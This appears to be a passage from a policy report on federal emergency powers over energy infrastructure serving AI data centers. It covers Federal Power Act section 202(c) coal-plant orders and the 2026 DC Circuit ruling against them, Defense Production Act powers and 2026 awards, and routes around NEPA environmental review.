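Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order in the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. The government replied that section 202(c) gives the secretary broad authority to prevent plants from closing (Goldberg, 2026, *Coal Plant Order Was Right Call, Energy Dept. Tells DC Circ*). At the May 2026 hearing, the government's lawyer told the judges there was "substantial evidence" of an emergency on MISO's grid, Utility Dive reported.

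The government had a reasonable argument based on the text of Section 202(c). The section lists a shortage of power plants among the causes of an emergency, and closing a plant makes such a shortage worse. It also leaves the choice of response to the department's judgment and does not require a state's agreement or a grid operator's request.

On September 11, 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously against the Department of Energy in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Cornelia Pillard gave three main reasons.

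The judges read "emergency" to mean an identified risk of a substantial electricity shortfall that calls for immediate action, and the Department of Energy had not shown one. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, they found that the department had described "the mere possibility" of a shortfall without specifying how severe it would be, when and where it would happen, or how likely it was.

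Pillard then looked at the neighboring provisions. Section 202(a) helps utilities plan together voluntarily through regional organizations such as MISO. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a company to connect to another and sell it power, but only if a state or utility asks. Only section 202(c) lets the federal government step in without a request. Pillard concluded from this sequence that Congress meant 202(c) essentially as a last resort, for when planning and requests had failed.

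Pillard's final reason was the division of power between the states and the federal government. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants companies may build and which may close, while the federal government has regulated interstate transmission and wholesale sales. Under the department's reading, the secretary could order whichever power plants he preferred in any state to run, bypassing the state's planning. Pillard noted that until 2025 the government had used 202(c) for short crises and not as a substitute for that planning.

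The D.C. Circuit therefore held that section 202(c) applies where a power shortage threatens substantial harm and the department itself, rather than the states, has to act at once. The requirement of a specific and immediate risk follows naturally from the word "emergency" and fits the department's 1981 regulations. The requirement that the states be unable or unwilling to act is easier to dispute, because it comes from the structure and history of the Federal Power Act rather than the words of section 202(c). The department's request for a rehearing focuses mainly on this second requirement, arguing that the judges were wrong to make the department defer to state decisions. Even if it wins that argument, the department will still have to show a specific and immediate risk.

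Under the ruling, the secretary could still treat AI demand as an emergency if, for example, new data centers in one region outgrew the supply so fast that blackouts were likely within weeks, and the states and the grid operator could not respond in time. A national forecast for 2030 would not be enough to justify emergency action.

*The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes the Campbell order as part of a larger shift of control over electricity from FERC, the expert regulator Congress chose, to the president. Pillard also warned that the government's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

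### What the ruling left in force

The court vacated only the first Campbell order, which had expired in August 2025. By the time of the ruling, Wright had renewed it five times, and the sixth order was in force.

The process itself causes this delay. Opponents of an order must first ask the Energy Department to reconsider, and can go to court only after it refuses or fails to answer. A court then takes months to decide, but each order expires after 90 days and a new one replaces it, so opponents have to start again each time. For example, the Michigan Attorney General (2026) filed a separate request of more than 90 pages against the fifth Campbell order. The court's reading of section 202(c) should make later challenges easier, but it does not automatically cancel the later orders.

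On October 26, the department asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request, arguing that the judges had restricted the department "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. By mid-November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, which could later go to the Supreme Court. A rehearing request normally delays the formal order that puts a ruling into effect.

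Wright has kept renewing the emergency orders. The dates below come from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) and, for the latest Florida order, the department's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026).

| Coal plant | First order | Renewed on or after the day of the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Centralia, Washington | December 16, 2025 | September 11, 2026 |
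| Schahfer, Indiana | December 23, 2025 | September 18, 2026 |
| Culley, Indiana | December 23, 2025 | September 18, 2026 |
| Craig, Colorado | December 30, 2025 | September 25, 2026 |
| Campbell, Michigan | May 23, 2025 | November 13, 2026 |
| Stanton, Florida | June 4, 2026 | November 30, 2026 |

The seventh Campbell order lasts until February 12, 2027. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as defying the court. The order does defy the court's reasoning, which the department has openly said it disagrees with, but no judge had ordered the department to close the plant or to stop issuing new orders.

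In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), Wright said that keeping plants like Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". The department cited a report by FERC and the grid's reliability organizations on the previous winter's storms. Environmental groups told Daly there was no evidence that Campbell had ever prevented an outage. Settling this would require showing that MISO would have run out of power on a particular day without Campbell, not just that the plant ran during a storm.

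The judges also left disputes over Campbell's costs to FERC, where they were still pending. The Sierra Club, one of the groups that sued, estimates that such orders have cost customers in six states more than $600 million, over half of it for Campbell.

### When the order falls on the data center

Wright has also used section 202(c) in a way that burdens data centers. Nearly every large data center has diesel generators that take over if the grid fails. On January 22, 2026, as a winter storm approached, he wrote to grid operators offering emergency orders that would let them call on these generators. Two days later he issued one to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, at its request. Six other grid operators and utilities received similar orders that winter.

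PJM's territory includes Virginia, which has hundreds of data centers. On May 17, 2026, during unusually hot weather, PJM asked for permission to direct data centers with backup generators to run on those instead of grid power, which it said would help avoid rolling blackouts, according to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. Wright approved the request the next day, for three days.

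PJM could use the generators only as a last resort, just before or during a Level 3 Energy Emergency Alert. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) explains that a grid operator may have to cut off ordinary customers at that level. A data center that switches to its own generators frees grid power for other customers. A company could continue training a model there for as long as its generators and fuel lasted.

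PJM received several more orders during the summer heat waves, and another on October 12 that was in effect from October 13 to 16. The Department of Energy explained in *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) that demand would be high while many power plants and transmission lines were closed for autumn maintenance. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that the October order covered "large-load customers", a category that includes data centers.

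These orders are much closer to the older use of section 202(c) than the Campbell orders are. A grid operator asked for each one, the danger lasted only days, and the order ended when the danger passed. They would probably meet the D.C. Circuit's test, since a state utility commission's planning cannot resolve a shortage caused by a heat wave arriving the next day.

They also shift some of the burden of a shortage to the large customers whose demand contributes to it. A data center's owner has to burn its own fuel and wear out its own engines, and has little protection if a generator fails during that time. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, about 25 times Campbell's capacity. Not all of it belongs to data centers, and Wright has said he would not call on generators at critical facilities.

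The orders can also expose people living nearby to more pollution. States review backup diesel engines less strictly partly because they expect the engines to run rarely. During a 202(c) order, an owner can run its engines beyond the limits in its permit if the emergency requires it, though the May order told owners to follow environmental rules as far as feasible. Running the engines a few days a year would add little pollution, but repeated orders in a place with many data centers, such as northern Virginia, could make the permits' assumption of rare use unrealistic.

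These costs may be small so far. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much grid operators had used the backup generators. Gibson Dunn still advises developers to check whether a site is likely to run short of power at peak times, and expects data center companies to negotiate harder over who bears the risk of losing grid power.

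## The Defense Production Act and the industries it has been used on

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president pay for a new transformer or make a manufacturer deliver one sooner. The energy secretary can't do either with a 202(c) order, though such an order can keep an old power plant running. Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, so that the government could use civilian factories to meet military needs.

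Congress let four of the Act's original seven titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four allowed the government to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. President Truman could have tried the requisition power when he took over the steel mills in 1952, but his lawyers told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too cumbersome. Under the three remaining titles, the president can put government orders first (Title I), pay companies to expand production (Title III) and use supporting powers (Title VII). Presidents have delegated most of this work to cabinet secretaries.

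### Priority ratings

Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a contract and fill it before its other orders. Officials do this by giving the order a priority rating. A "DO" rating puts it ahead of all unrated orders, and a "DX" rating puts it ahead of DO orders too. The supplier must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rating on a missile also applies to the company that makes its circuit boards. The government still pays for what it orders. Deliberately ignoring a rating is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

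Most rated orders are routine. The Defense Department places about 300,000 of them a year, according to a 2020 *New York Times* report by Kanno-Youngs and Swanson.

A rating changes who gets a product first but does not create more of it. In December 2020, rated orders for COVID-19 vaccines took over factory time that the drug company Horizon had booked to make Tepezza, a treatment for an eye disease that can threaten sight. Patients faced a shortage that lasted into the following spring. A rating on a transformer for an AI campus's power plant would make another buyer wait longer.

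The president can also allocate a material, which means controlling how companies distribute it in the civilian market. To do that, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship.

Congress added a separate energy provision in 1975. It allows priority treatment for equipment and services that are scarce and critical to producing energy or building energy facilities. Energy Department regulations let private developers apply for this treatment. A gas turbine or transformer for a plant that serves a data center could qualify, but the data center's servers probably could not.

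### Purchases, loans and commitments

Title III lets the government share a manufacturer's financial risk. Officials can guarantee a private loan, lend money directly, or use section 303, which covers purchases, subsidies and purchase commitments. In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a set amount of a product, which makes it less risky for a company to build a factory before it has enough private customers.

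Section 303 has more safeguards than the rest of the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must first personally determine that certain conditions exist. The executive branch must also notify Congress of the industrial shortfall that the money will address. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress.

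The president can waive these requirements during a declared national emergency, or if he finds that quick action is needed to avoid a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Biden waived them for supply chains in February 2023, and Trump waived them for energy in April 2026.

Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, $10 billion of it in a single pandemic law. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone. The government has also begun to use section 303 to buy shares in companies, although the section does not explicitly mention equity. In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company.

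### Information, agreements and legal protection

Section 705, in Title VII, gives the president broad power to demand information. He can require reports, inspect records and subpoena any person if he considers it necessary to administer the Act. Officials generally have to keep the answers confidential, so a company could tell the federal government about a problem at its plant without the neighbors or the state learning of it. Biden used section 705 in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models.

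Section 708 lets competitors cooperate under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant secretary of defense, said such agreements would allow companies to "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply problems, as Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. The Energy Department used Section 708 in 2025 to bring nuclear fuel companies together.

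Section 707 protects a company from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It usually protects suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they delayed. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it broadly in a dispute over airliners that McDonnell Douglas had delivered late during the Vietnam War, accepting that informal government pressure to put military work first could excuse the delay.

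Section 707 is worded broadly enough that a company might also use it against a claim for injury or pollution, but the company would need to show that the harm resulted from obeying the government. A power plant owner who received a DPA grant and then exceeded a pollution limit would have a weak argument, because accepting a grant does not require the owner to violate a permit.

Section 709 exempts DPA rules from the ordinary federal procedure for making regulations. Agencies must still publish a rule and normally allow 30 days for comment, but they can issue a temporary rule without waiting if they find that circumstances are urgent.

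### How "national defense" came to cover energy

Every main power in the Act depends on the definition of national defense, which Congress has repeatedly widened. It added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. The definition now also includes space, stockpiling, homeland security and "military and energy production or construction".

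A power plant therefore fits the definition even if no military base uses its electricity. A commercial data center fits less clearly. The president would probably have to call it critical infrastructure, which the Act defines as systems so vital that their loss would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. Some data centers may meet that standard, but the case is harder to make for a planned one, since nobody depends on it yet.

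Congress did not limit the Act to fossil fuels. Its statement of policy encourages the use of renewable energy, including wind and solar, to strengthen the industrial base, as legal scholar Dan Farber points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026). Trump's energy emergency leaves those sources out, so he uses the Act for a narrower range of energy sources than it covers.

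### Gas, ventilators and heat pumps

In January 2001, natural gas suppliers threatened to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy, because they doubted it could pay. President Bill Clinton used the DPA and a natural gas law to order them to continue. President George W. Bush extended the orders for two weeks and then let them expire. The gas kept flowing, but the utility filed for bankruptcy in April. Senator Phil Gramm, who chaired the committee responsible for the DPA, questioned what the utility's debts had to do with national defense.

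The government used the Act on a much larger scale during the pandemic. In April 2020, the health department gave General Motors a rated contract worth $489 million for 30,000 ventilators, which the company finished by the end of August. General Motors had started converting a factory before Trump invoked the Act, so it is hard to know how much the rating sped up the work. Congress had also provided $1 billion for DPA purchases in March 2020. Gregg and Torbati reported in *The Washington Post* (2020) that the Pentagon directed about two-thirds of this money to defense contractors, for products such as jet engine parts and body armor. The Pentagon replied that the pandemic had also put those suppliers at risk.

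In June 2022, Biden issued section 303 determinations for solar panel parts, insulation, heat pumps, hydrogen equipment, and transformers and other grid components. Congress appropriated $500 million for the DPA that August, and the Energy Department spent its half on heat pumps. The first awards, in November 2023, gave $169 million to nine projects. Transformers and other grid components received none of that money, although utilities already faced long waits for transformers.

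Some members of Congress objected that clean energy was not a defense need. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that both parties have used an expanding definition of defense to subsidize industries they favor. The heat pump awards and the coal awards that followed under Trump support that criticism about equally well.

### The meatpacking order

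None of these uses put much pressure on safety regulators, but the order of April 28, 2020 did. By then, COVID-19 outbreaks had closed about 20 American meat plants. Employees in these plants work close together in cold rooms, and many were falling ill. Local health departments wanted some plants to close until they were safer, while the companies warned of a meat shortage.

In Executive Order 13917, Trump found that meat and poultry met the Act's test for a scarce and critical material. He gave Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue the power to ensure that processors kept operating in line with federal health guidance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, had issued that guidance two days earlier. It recommended measures such as barriers and spacing between workers but was not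 binding.

About a week before Trump signed the executive order to keep meatpacking plants open, the North American Meat Institute, a trade group, sent the Agriculture Department a very similar draft, according to emails obtained by ProPublica (Grabell and Yeung, *Emails Show the Meatpacking Industry Drafted an Executive Order to Keep Plants Open*, 2020). A House subcommittee with a Democratic majority later traced an early draft to the legal department of Tyson Foods, one of the largest meat companies. The subcommittee's 2022 report takes its title from an email in which an industry lobbyist wrote, "Now to get rid of those pesky health departments!"

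Industries often send officials draft language, and a company that would profit from fixing a shortage can still be right that the shortage exists. Lusk, Tonsor and Schulz (2021), in *Beef and Pork Marketing Margins and Price Spreads during COVID-19*, found that beef and pork plants were processing only about 60 percent of the previous year's volume at the worst point. The subcommittee, however, pointed to hundreds of millions of pounds of pork in cold storage and to high exports, and concluded that companies had exaggerated the danger to American consumers. The fall in production did not show that the country was about to run out of meat.

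Federal officials used Trump's order to discourage plant closures, although it did not cancel local health orders and Perdue never followed it with a binding order to a particular plant. On the day Trump signed it, the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, announced that state and local authorities should not read the federal guidance as allowing them to close a plant or impose different procedures. The department also said it would consider supporting employers in court if they had tried in good faith to follow the guidance. A week later, Perdue wrote to companies and governors that closed plants should reopen as soon as the guidance allowed, and that he might take further action under the DPA. The Agriculture Department soon announced that 14 plants were reopening.

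Local officials could still act if they resisted this pressure. In August 2020, after eight workers had died, Merced County, California, ordered Foster Farms to close its main chicken plant in Livingston. The county delayed the closure for several days while the company and federal agriculture officials objected, but the plant then closed for about a week.

Federal enforcement was weak. OSHA fined Smithfield Foods $13,494 over an outbreak at its pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, where nearly 1,300 workers had caught the virus and four had died. OSHA said this was the maximum fine for the violation it had found.

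**Infections and deaths.** Dyal and colleagues at the CDC counted 4,913 cases and 20 deaths among workers at 115 plants through April 27, the day before Trump signed the order. In a second CDC count, Waltenburg and colleagues found 16,233 cases and 86 deaths at 239 plants through May 31. More testing and wider reporting explain part of the increase. The House subcommittee found at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths at the five largest companies by February 2021.

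The virus also spread from the plants to the towns around them. In *Livestock plants and COVID-19 transmission* (2020), Taylor, Boulos and Almond compared counties with and without large plants. They estimated that by July 21, 2020, the plants were associated with 236,000 to 310,000 cases, or 6 to 8 percent of the national total, and 4,300 to 5,200 deaths. They attributed most of these cases and deaths to spread outside the plants.

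None of these figures measures the effect of Trump's order, because many workers caught the virus before he signed it and some plants would have reopened anyway. The Meat Institute criticized the subcommittee for ignoring the protections that companies had installed and the later fall in infections. To isolate the order's effect, researchers would need to know which plants would have stayed closed without it, and for how long. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that federal officials pressed for reopening during a serious outbreak and told local regulators that federal guidance gave them no authority to stop the reopenings.

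Families of workers who had died sued Tyson in state courts. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had kept its plants open under the direction of federal officials. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Iowa and nearby states, rejected that argument. It reasoned that the workers had caught the virus before Trump signed the order, and that calling an industry critical does not make a private company an agent of the government. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), finding that the government had given Tyson at most "strong encouragement" and had not ordered it to stay open.

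These rulings decided which courts should hear the cases, so they left open how far section 707 protects a company from claims by injured workers. Still, they make that defense difficult to use without a binding order, because the company has to show that it was complying with one.

The executive order helped Smithfield more directly. Workers at its plant in Milan, Missouri, had asked a federal judge to require better protection from the virus. On May 5, 2020, the judge dismissed their case, partly because the order had put federal agencies in charge of overseeing such plants. The workers therefore had to rely on OSHA, which was issuing few penalties.

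The meatpacking case suggests how the DPA could weaken site oversight of AI infrastructure without overriding any permit. A state air regulator might hesitate to shut down a power plant that the president had called essential to national defense, particularly if federal officials offered to support the owner in court. But power plants need written permits with numerical limits, and a regulator who can point to a clear violation is in a stronger position than health departments were in 2020, when they were working out rules during an outbreak.

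### The April 2026 determinations

On April 20, 2026, Trump issued several section 303 determinations on energy. Johnson (2026), in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy And Infrastructure Strategy*, describes the three that concern the power sector:

- **Grid equipment** covers transformers, transmission lines, substations, circuit breakers and the materials and tools that manufacturers need to make them.
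- **Coal and baseload power** covers mining, rail and barge transport, export terminals, stockpiles, and work to extend the lives of coal plants.
- **Large-scale energy infrastructure** covers engineering, buying and preparing sites, permitting, early financing and domestic manufacturing.

Trump justified the coal determination partly by citing the energy demands of emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence, along with those of military bases and industrial growth. The third determination could have the widest effect on AI infrastructure because it covers much of the early work on a large power project.

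In each determination, Trump made the three findings that section 303 normally requires. He found that the resources were essential to national defense, that industry could not reasonably provide them in time without presidential action, and that section 303 was the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get them. He also invoked his energy emergency declaration to waive other requirements of the Act.

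The waiver is one of the clearest practical uses of that declaration. It lets the Energy Department spend more than $50 million on a single shortfall without a specific act of Congress. If the energy emergency lapses in January 2027, Trump could still issue a waiver, but only by finding that the shortfall would severely impair national defense.

The determinations do not require companies to do anything, and Johnson notes that DPA support does not automatically replace other legal requirements. A coal plant that receives DPA funding still needs its air permit. Federal funding can also trigger a NEPA study, which adds a check.

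### Where the money went

The Energy Department could already draw on $1 billion that Republicans in Congress had put in their July 2025 budget law for the DPA, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) explains that they wrote no instructions for spending it, to avoid breaking the rules for budget bills, but had fossil fuel projects in mind. In March 2026, Trump gave Wright authority to provide the incentives.

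By late October the department had announced these awards, most of them as maximum amounts:

| Project | Amount | Month announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades at 13 coal power plants | Up to $425 million | June |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million | June |
| Oil refineries | Up to $150 million | October |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million | October |
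| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | October |

The refinery figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), and the others from Roll Call. They add up to $742 million, about two-thirds of it for coal. The department also plans to fund a second high-voltage link between southcentral and interior Alaska, partly to serve military bases, according to its *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026).

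Little of this money goes directly toward easing the shortage of grid equipment that slows data center construction. The Virginia and West Virginia project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, less than a third of what a one-gigawatt campus needs. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the department turned to DPA money for the grid as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out. The coal upgrades could help meet demand from AI, but the refineries and the export terminal will not supply electricity to American data centers.

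The October announcements led to a charge of favoritism. Roll Call reported that three of them came within about a week, shortly before the November midterm elections, and that each involved a Republican in a contested race. Representative Mike Lawler, whose race was a toss-up, joined Wright in New York to announce the pipeline money. Representative John McGuire appeared with Wright in Virginia. Vice President JD Vance announced support for a refinery in Tyler, Texas, while campaigning there for the Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton.

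The administration defends the projects as necessary for national security and lower prices. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026), officials called the lines essential to national defense, and Vance said the Texas refinery would help supply the military as well as drivers. Some facts also fit poorly with simple favoritism. The Oakland terminal is in a heavily Democratic city, and developers had wanted to build the Constitution Pipeline for more than a decade.

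The timing is good evidence that the administration used the announcements to help its candidates, but weaker evidence that politics decided which projects got the money. To test the second claim, someone would need the list of projects the department considered and its reasons for choosing among them. Congress set no criteria for the $1 billion, and the waiver removed one of legislators' chances to ask for those reasons.

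Experts doubted the administration's claim that the refinery money would lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

### When the Act expires

Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, recently for only a few months each time. In December 2025, Congress moved the expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a temporary funding bill, then moved it to December 11. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 in August and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day.

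Government funding runs out on the same date. In late November, senators expected another temporary funding bill lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). By December 7, Senate leaders wanted a large package that might include the annual defense policy bill, while House Republicans reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Congress has extended the DPA through both kinds of bill before, so it could use either again.

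According to the law firm Haynes Boone, a lapse would stop agencies from issuing new rated contracts, although they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts they had already awarded. The Energy Department would probably also have to delay new section 303 awards, even though it would still have the money. Some provisions never expire, including the liability protection in section 707 and the voluntary agreements in section 708, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

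Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The longer lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the whole Gulf War, when the Pentagon relied on other laws to get its orders filled first.

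## Exemptions from environmental review and what followed them

A Defense Production Act grant can trigger a NEPA study. Under limits Congress set in 2023, an agency normally has up to a year to write an environmental assessment and up to two years to write an environmental impact statement. Developers and officials can avoid a full study in four ways, only one of which depends on an emergency.

### Four routes around a full study

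Agencies avoid most studies through categorical exclusions. Even when a project fits an exclusion, the agency must check for extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered species at the site. But the Council on Environmental Quality's *Guidance on Emergencies and the National Environmental Policy Act* (2026) tells agencies that such a circumstance does not by itself rule out an exclusion. The council is the White House office that oversees NEPA. Agencies can also borrow each other's exclusions, and the Trump administration has sought new ones for data centers.

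Exclusions become dangerous when agencies apply them to unusually risky projects. In April 2009 the Interior Department used one to approve BP's plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. A year later the well blew out, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. An environmental study might not have prevented the accident, since the immediate causes included bad cement and a misread pressure test, but it could have led officials to look harder at how BP would handle a large spill. Interior restricted its use of exclusions for deepwater drilling in August 2010.

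In an emergency, a federal agency can use alternative arrangements that shorten or postpone the environmental review required by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). If the agency expects significant environmental effects, it consults the Council on Environmental Quality about the arrangements, such as a shorter comment period or an assessment written while work goes on. Otherwise, it can choose the arrangements itself. According to the council's guidance, these arrangements do not waive NEPA or change what other environmental laws require.

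The legal basis for alternative arrangements is weak. NEPA has no emergency provision, as Kranz points out. The council created the procedure through its own guidelines and regulations in the 1970s and withdrew the regulations in April 2025. Agencies now rely on their own procedures and on council guidance that has no legal force.

Congress can also exempt a project by statute, or authorize an official to waive NEPA. Unlike an agency, it can restrict lawsuits as well.

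Finally, a developer can avoid the need for a federal decision by building on private land, declining federal grants and keeping out of wetlands. This sometimes helps the environment, for example by leaving wetlands unfilled. But agencies have also come to count fewer projects as federal. Beveridge & Diamond's *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025) shows that definitions vary from a broad one that covers effects "potentially" subject to federal control to a narrower one that requires substantial federal control. The council's 2025 template for agency procedures would give agencies wide discretion to presume that a project falls outside NEPA, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025).

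| Route | Who decides | What the public loses | Whether a court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The agency | The study, and usually the chance to comment on the project | Yes: whether the project fits the class and whether the agency overlooked special circumstances |
| Alternative arrangements | The agency, after consulting the council if it expects significant effects | Time to comment, and often the draft study | Yes, though judges have often deferred on whether an emergency exists |
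| Statutory exemption | Congress, or an official it has authorized | The study, and sometimes the protection of other laws | As far as the statute allows; some permit little more than constitutional claims |
| No federal decision | The developer, subject to the agency's view of what counts as federal | The federal study, but not state or local review | Only if a federal agency has made a decision that someone can challenge |

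### Exemptions that Congress passed, and one it refused

In 1968 oil companies found the largest oil field in North America at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. They applied the next year to build an 800-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez, and planned to bury most of it. Much of the ground was permafrost, which the hot oil could thaw, causing the ground to collapse. In April 1970 a federal judge halted the project, partly because the Interior Department had not done the study required by NEPA, then less than four months old.

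The Interior Department finished a multivolume impact statement on the Trans-Alaska pipeline in 1972. By then, government geologists had calculated how far a buried hot pipe would thaw the ground around it. The companies changed the design and eventually built about 420 miles of the pipeline above ground.

A second ruling stopped the pipeline in February 1973, because the companies needed a wider strip of federal land than a 1920 law allowed. Congress rewrote that law and, in the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act, ordered officials to approve the pipeline without further action under NEPA. The Senate tied on the exemption, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. President Richard Nixon signed the Act in November 1973, a month after Arab oil producers began an embargo. Opponents had 60 days to sue over an approval and could argue only that officials had violated the Constitution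 or exceeded their powers under the Act.

By then, the government had been studying the pipeline for more than three years. Congress also kept other controls. It made the pipeline's owners and the tanker operators pay for spills up to set limits, even without proof of fault. The Interior Department attached construction conditions to the use of federal land. In 1976, an audit found nearly 4,000 questionable welds, and federal officials made the builders deal with them before oil flowed in 1977.

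Congress refused a broader power in 1980. During the oil crisis in the summer of 1979, President Jimmy Carter had proposed an Energy Mobilization Board, modeled on the War Production Board of the Second World War. The board would choose important energy projects, set deadlines for federal, state and local decisions, and make some decisions itself if an agency missed its deadline. Both houses passed versions of the bill, and the final compromise also included a procedure for waiving federal laws that impeded a project, with Congress's approval. Republicans worried about state authority and Democrats worried about environmental law opposed it. In June 1980 the House voted 232 to 131 to send the bill back to committee, and it never returned.

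Carter had wanted the board mainly to speed up approval of plants that would make synthetic fuel from coal and oil shale. Oil prices then fell, and Exxon abandoned its giant Colorado shale project in May 1982. The board might have rushed the approval of plants that nobody needed a few years later.

The 1980 vote is only weak evidence that today's emergency permits are illegal. Congress refused to let a federal board overrule states and seek waivers of environmental laws, but agencies using alternative arrangements only shorten their own studies. The vote would matter more if a president tried to impose deadlines on state regulators without a statute authorizing them, because a similar refusal by Congress counted against Truman in the steel mill case.

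The exemption closest to AI infrastructure covers the factories that make its chips. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered manufacturers billions of dollars in subsidies, but companies feared that accepting the money would trigger NEPA studies and delay construction. On October 2, 2024, President Biden signed a law exempting a subsidized plant if construction started by the end of that year, if the federal aid consisted only of loans or loan guarantees, or if a grant covered no more than a tenth of the cost. Congress declared no emergency, and members of both parties supported the bill. Environmental groups objected that chip plants use hazardous chemicals and a lot of water.

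The exempted plants still need air and water permits, and a state can require its own study, as New York did for Micron's complex near Syracuse. It is too early to know what damage, if any, the missing federal studies would have prevented. Congress also kept the security conditions on the subsidies, including a ten-year restriction on expanding advanced chip production in China. Congress could likewise exempt an AI developer's data center from NEPA while making federal support depend on safety testing of its models.

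### Emergency arrangements before 2025

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Emergencies and NEPA* lists about 50 alternative arrangements since 1980. Most responded to a particular fire, flood, failing dam or disease outbreak, but the earliest listed was for a car factory.

In 1980 General Motors threatened to build a new plant outside Detroit unless the city delivered a cleared site by May 1981. Michigan's governor declared an economic emergency in the city. On September 22 Detroit and federal housing officials asked the Council on Environmental Quality to let them use federal loan guarantees to buy and clear the land before finishing the usual NEPA process. The council agreed two days later, on condition that they reduce the harm and notify the people affected. A federal court upheld the arrangement in *Crosby v. Young* (1981). The city then moved out about 4,200 people, most of them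 from the Poletown neighborhood.

This is the closest precedent for an AI campus, because officials treated a company's deadline and the threat of losing jobs as an emergency. But it is old, and later judges have interpreted "emergency" more literally.

The Air Force faced a more conventional emergency after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In a 1987 impact statement for Westover Air Force Base in Massachusetts, it had promised not to schedule routine flights of its C-5A transport planes between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. In September 1990 it began flying them around the clock to supply troops in the Gulf. The council had accepted the crisis as an emergency in August but did not set conditions for the flights until March 19, 1991. Neighbors sued six days later, arguing that the emergency was over now that the fighting had ended.

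Judge Frank Freedman ruled for the Air Force that May, in an opinion reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter as *Valley Citizens for a Safe Environment v. Vest* (1991). He asked only whether the finding of an emergency was "arbitrary and capricious", the lenient test courts apply to most agency decisions. The Air Force passed that test by describing specific problems. Westover was one of only two American staging bases for C-5As flying to the Gulf, and the other was nearly full. Freedman noted that the Air Force had not relied on vague appeals to national security.

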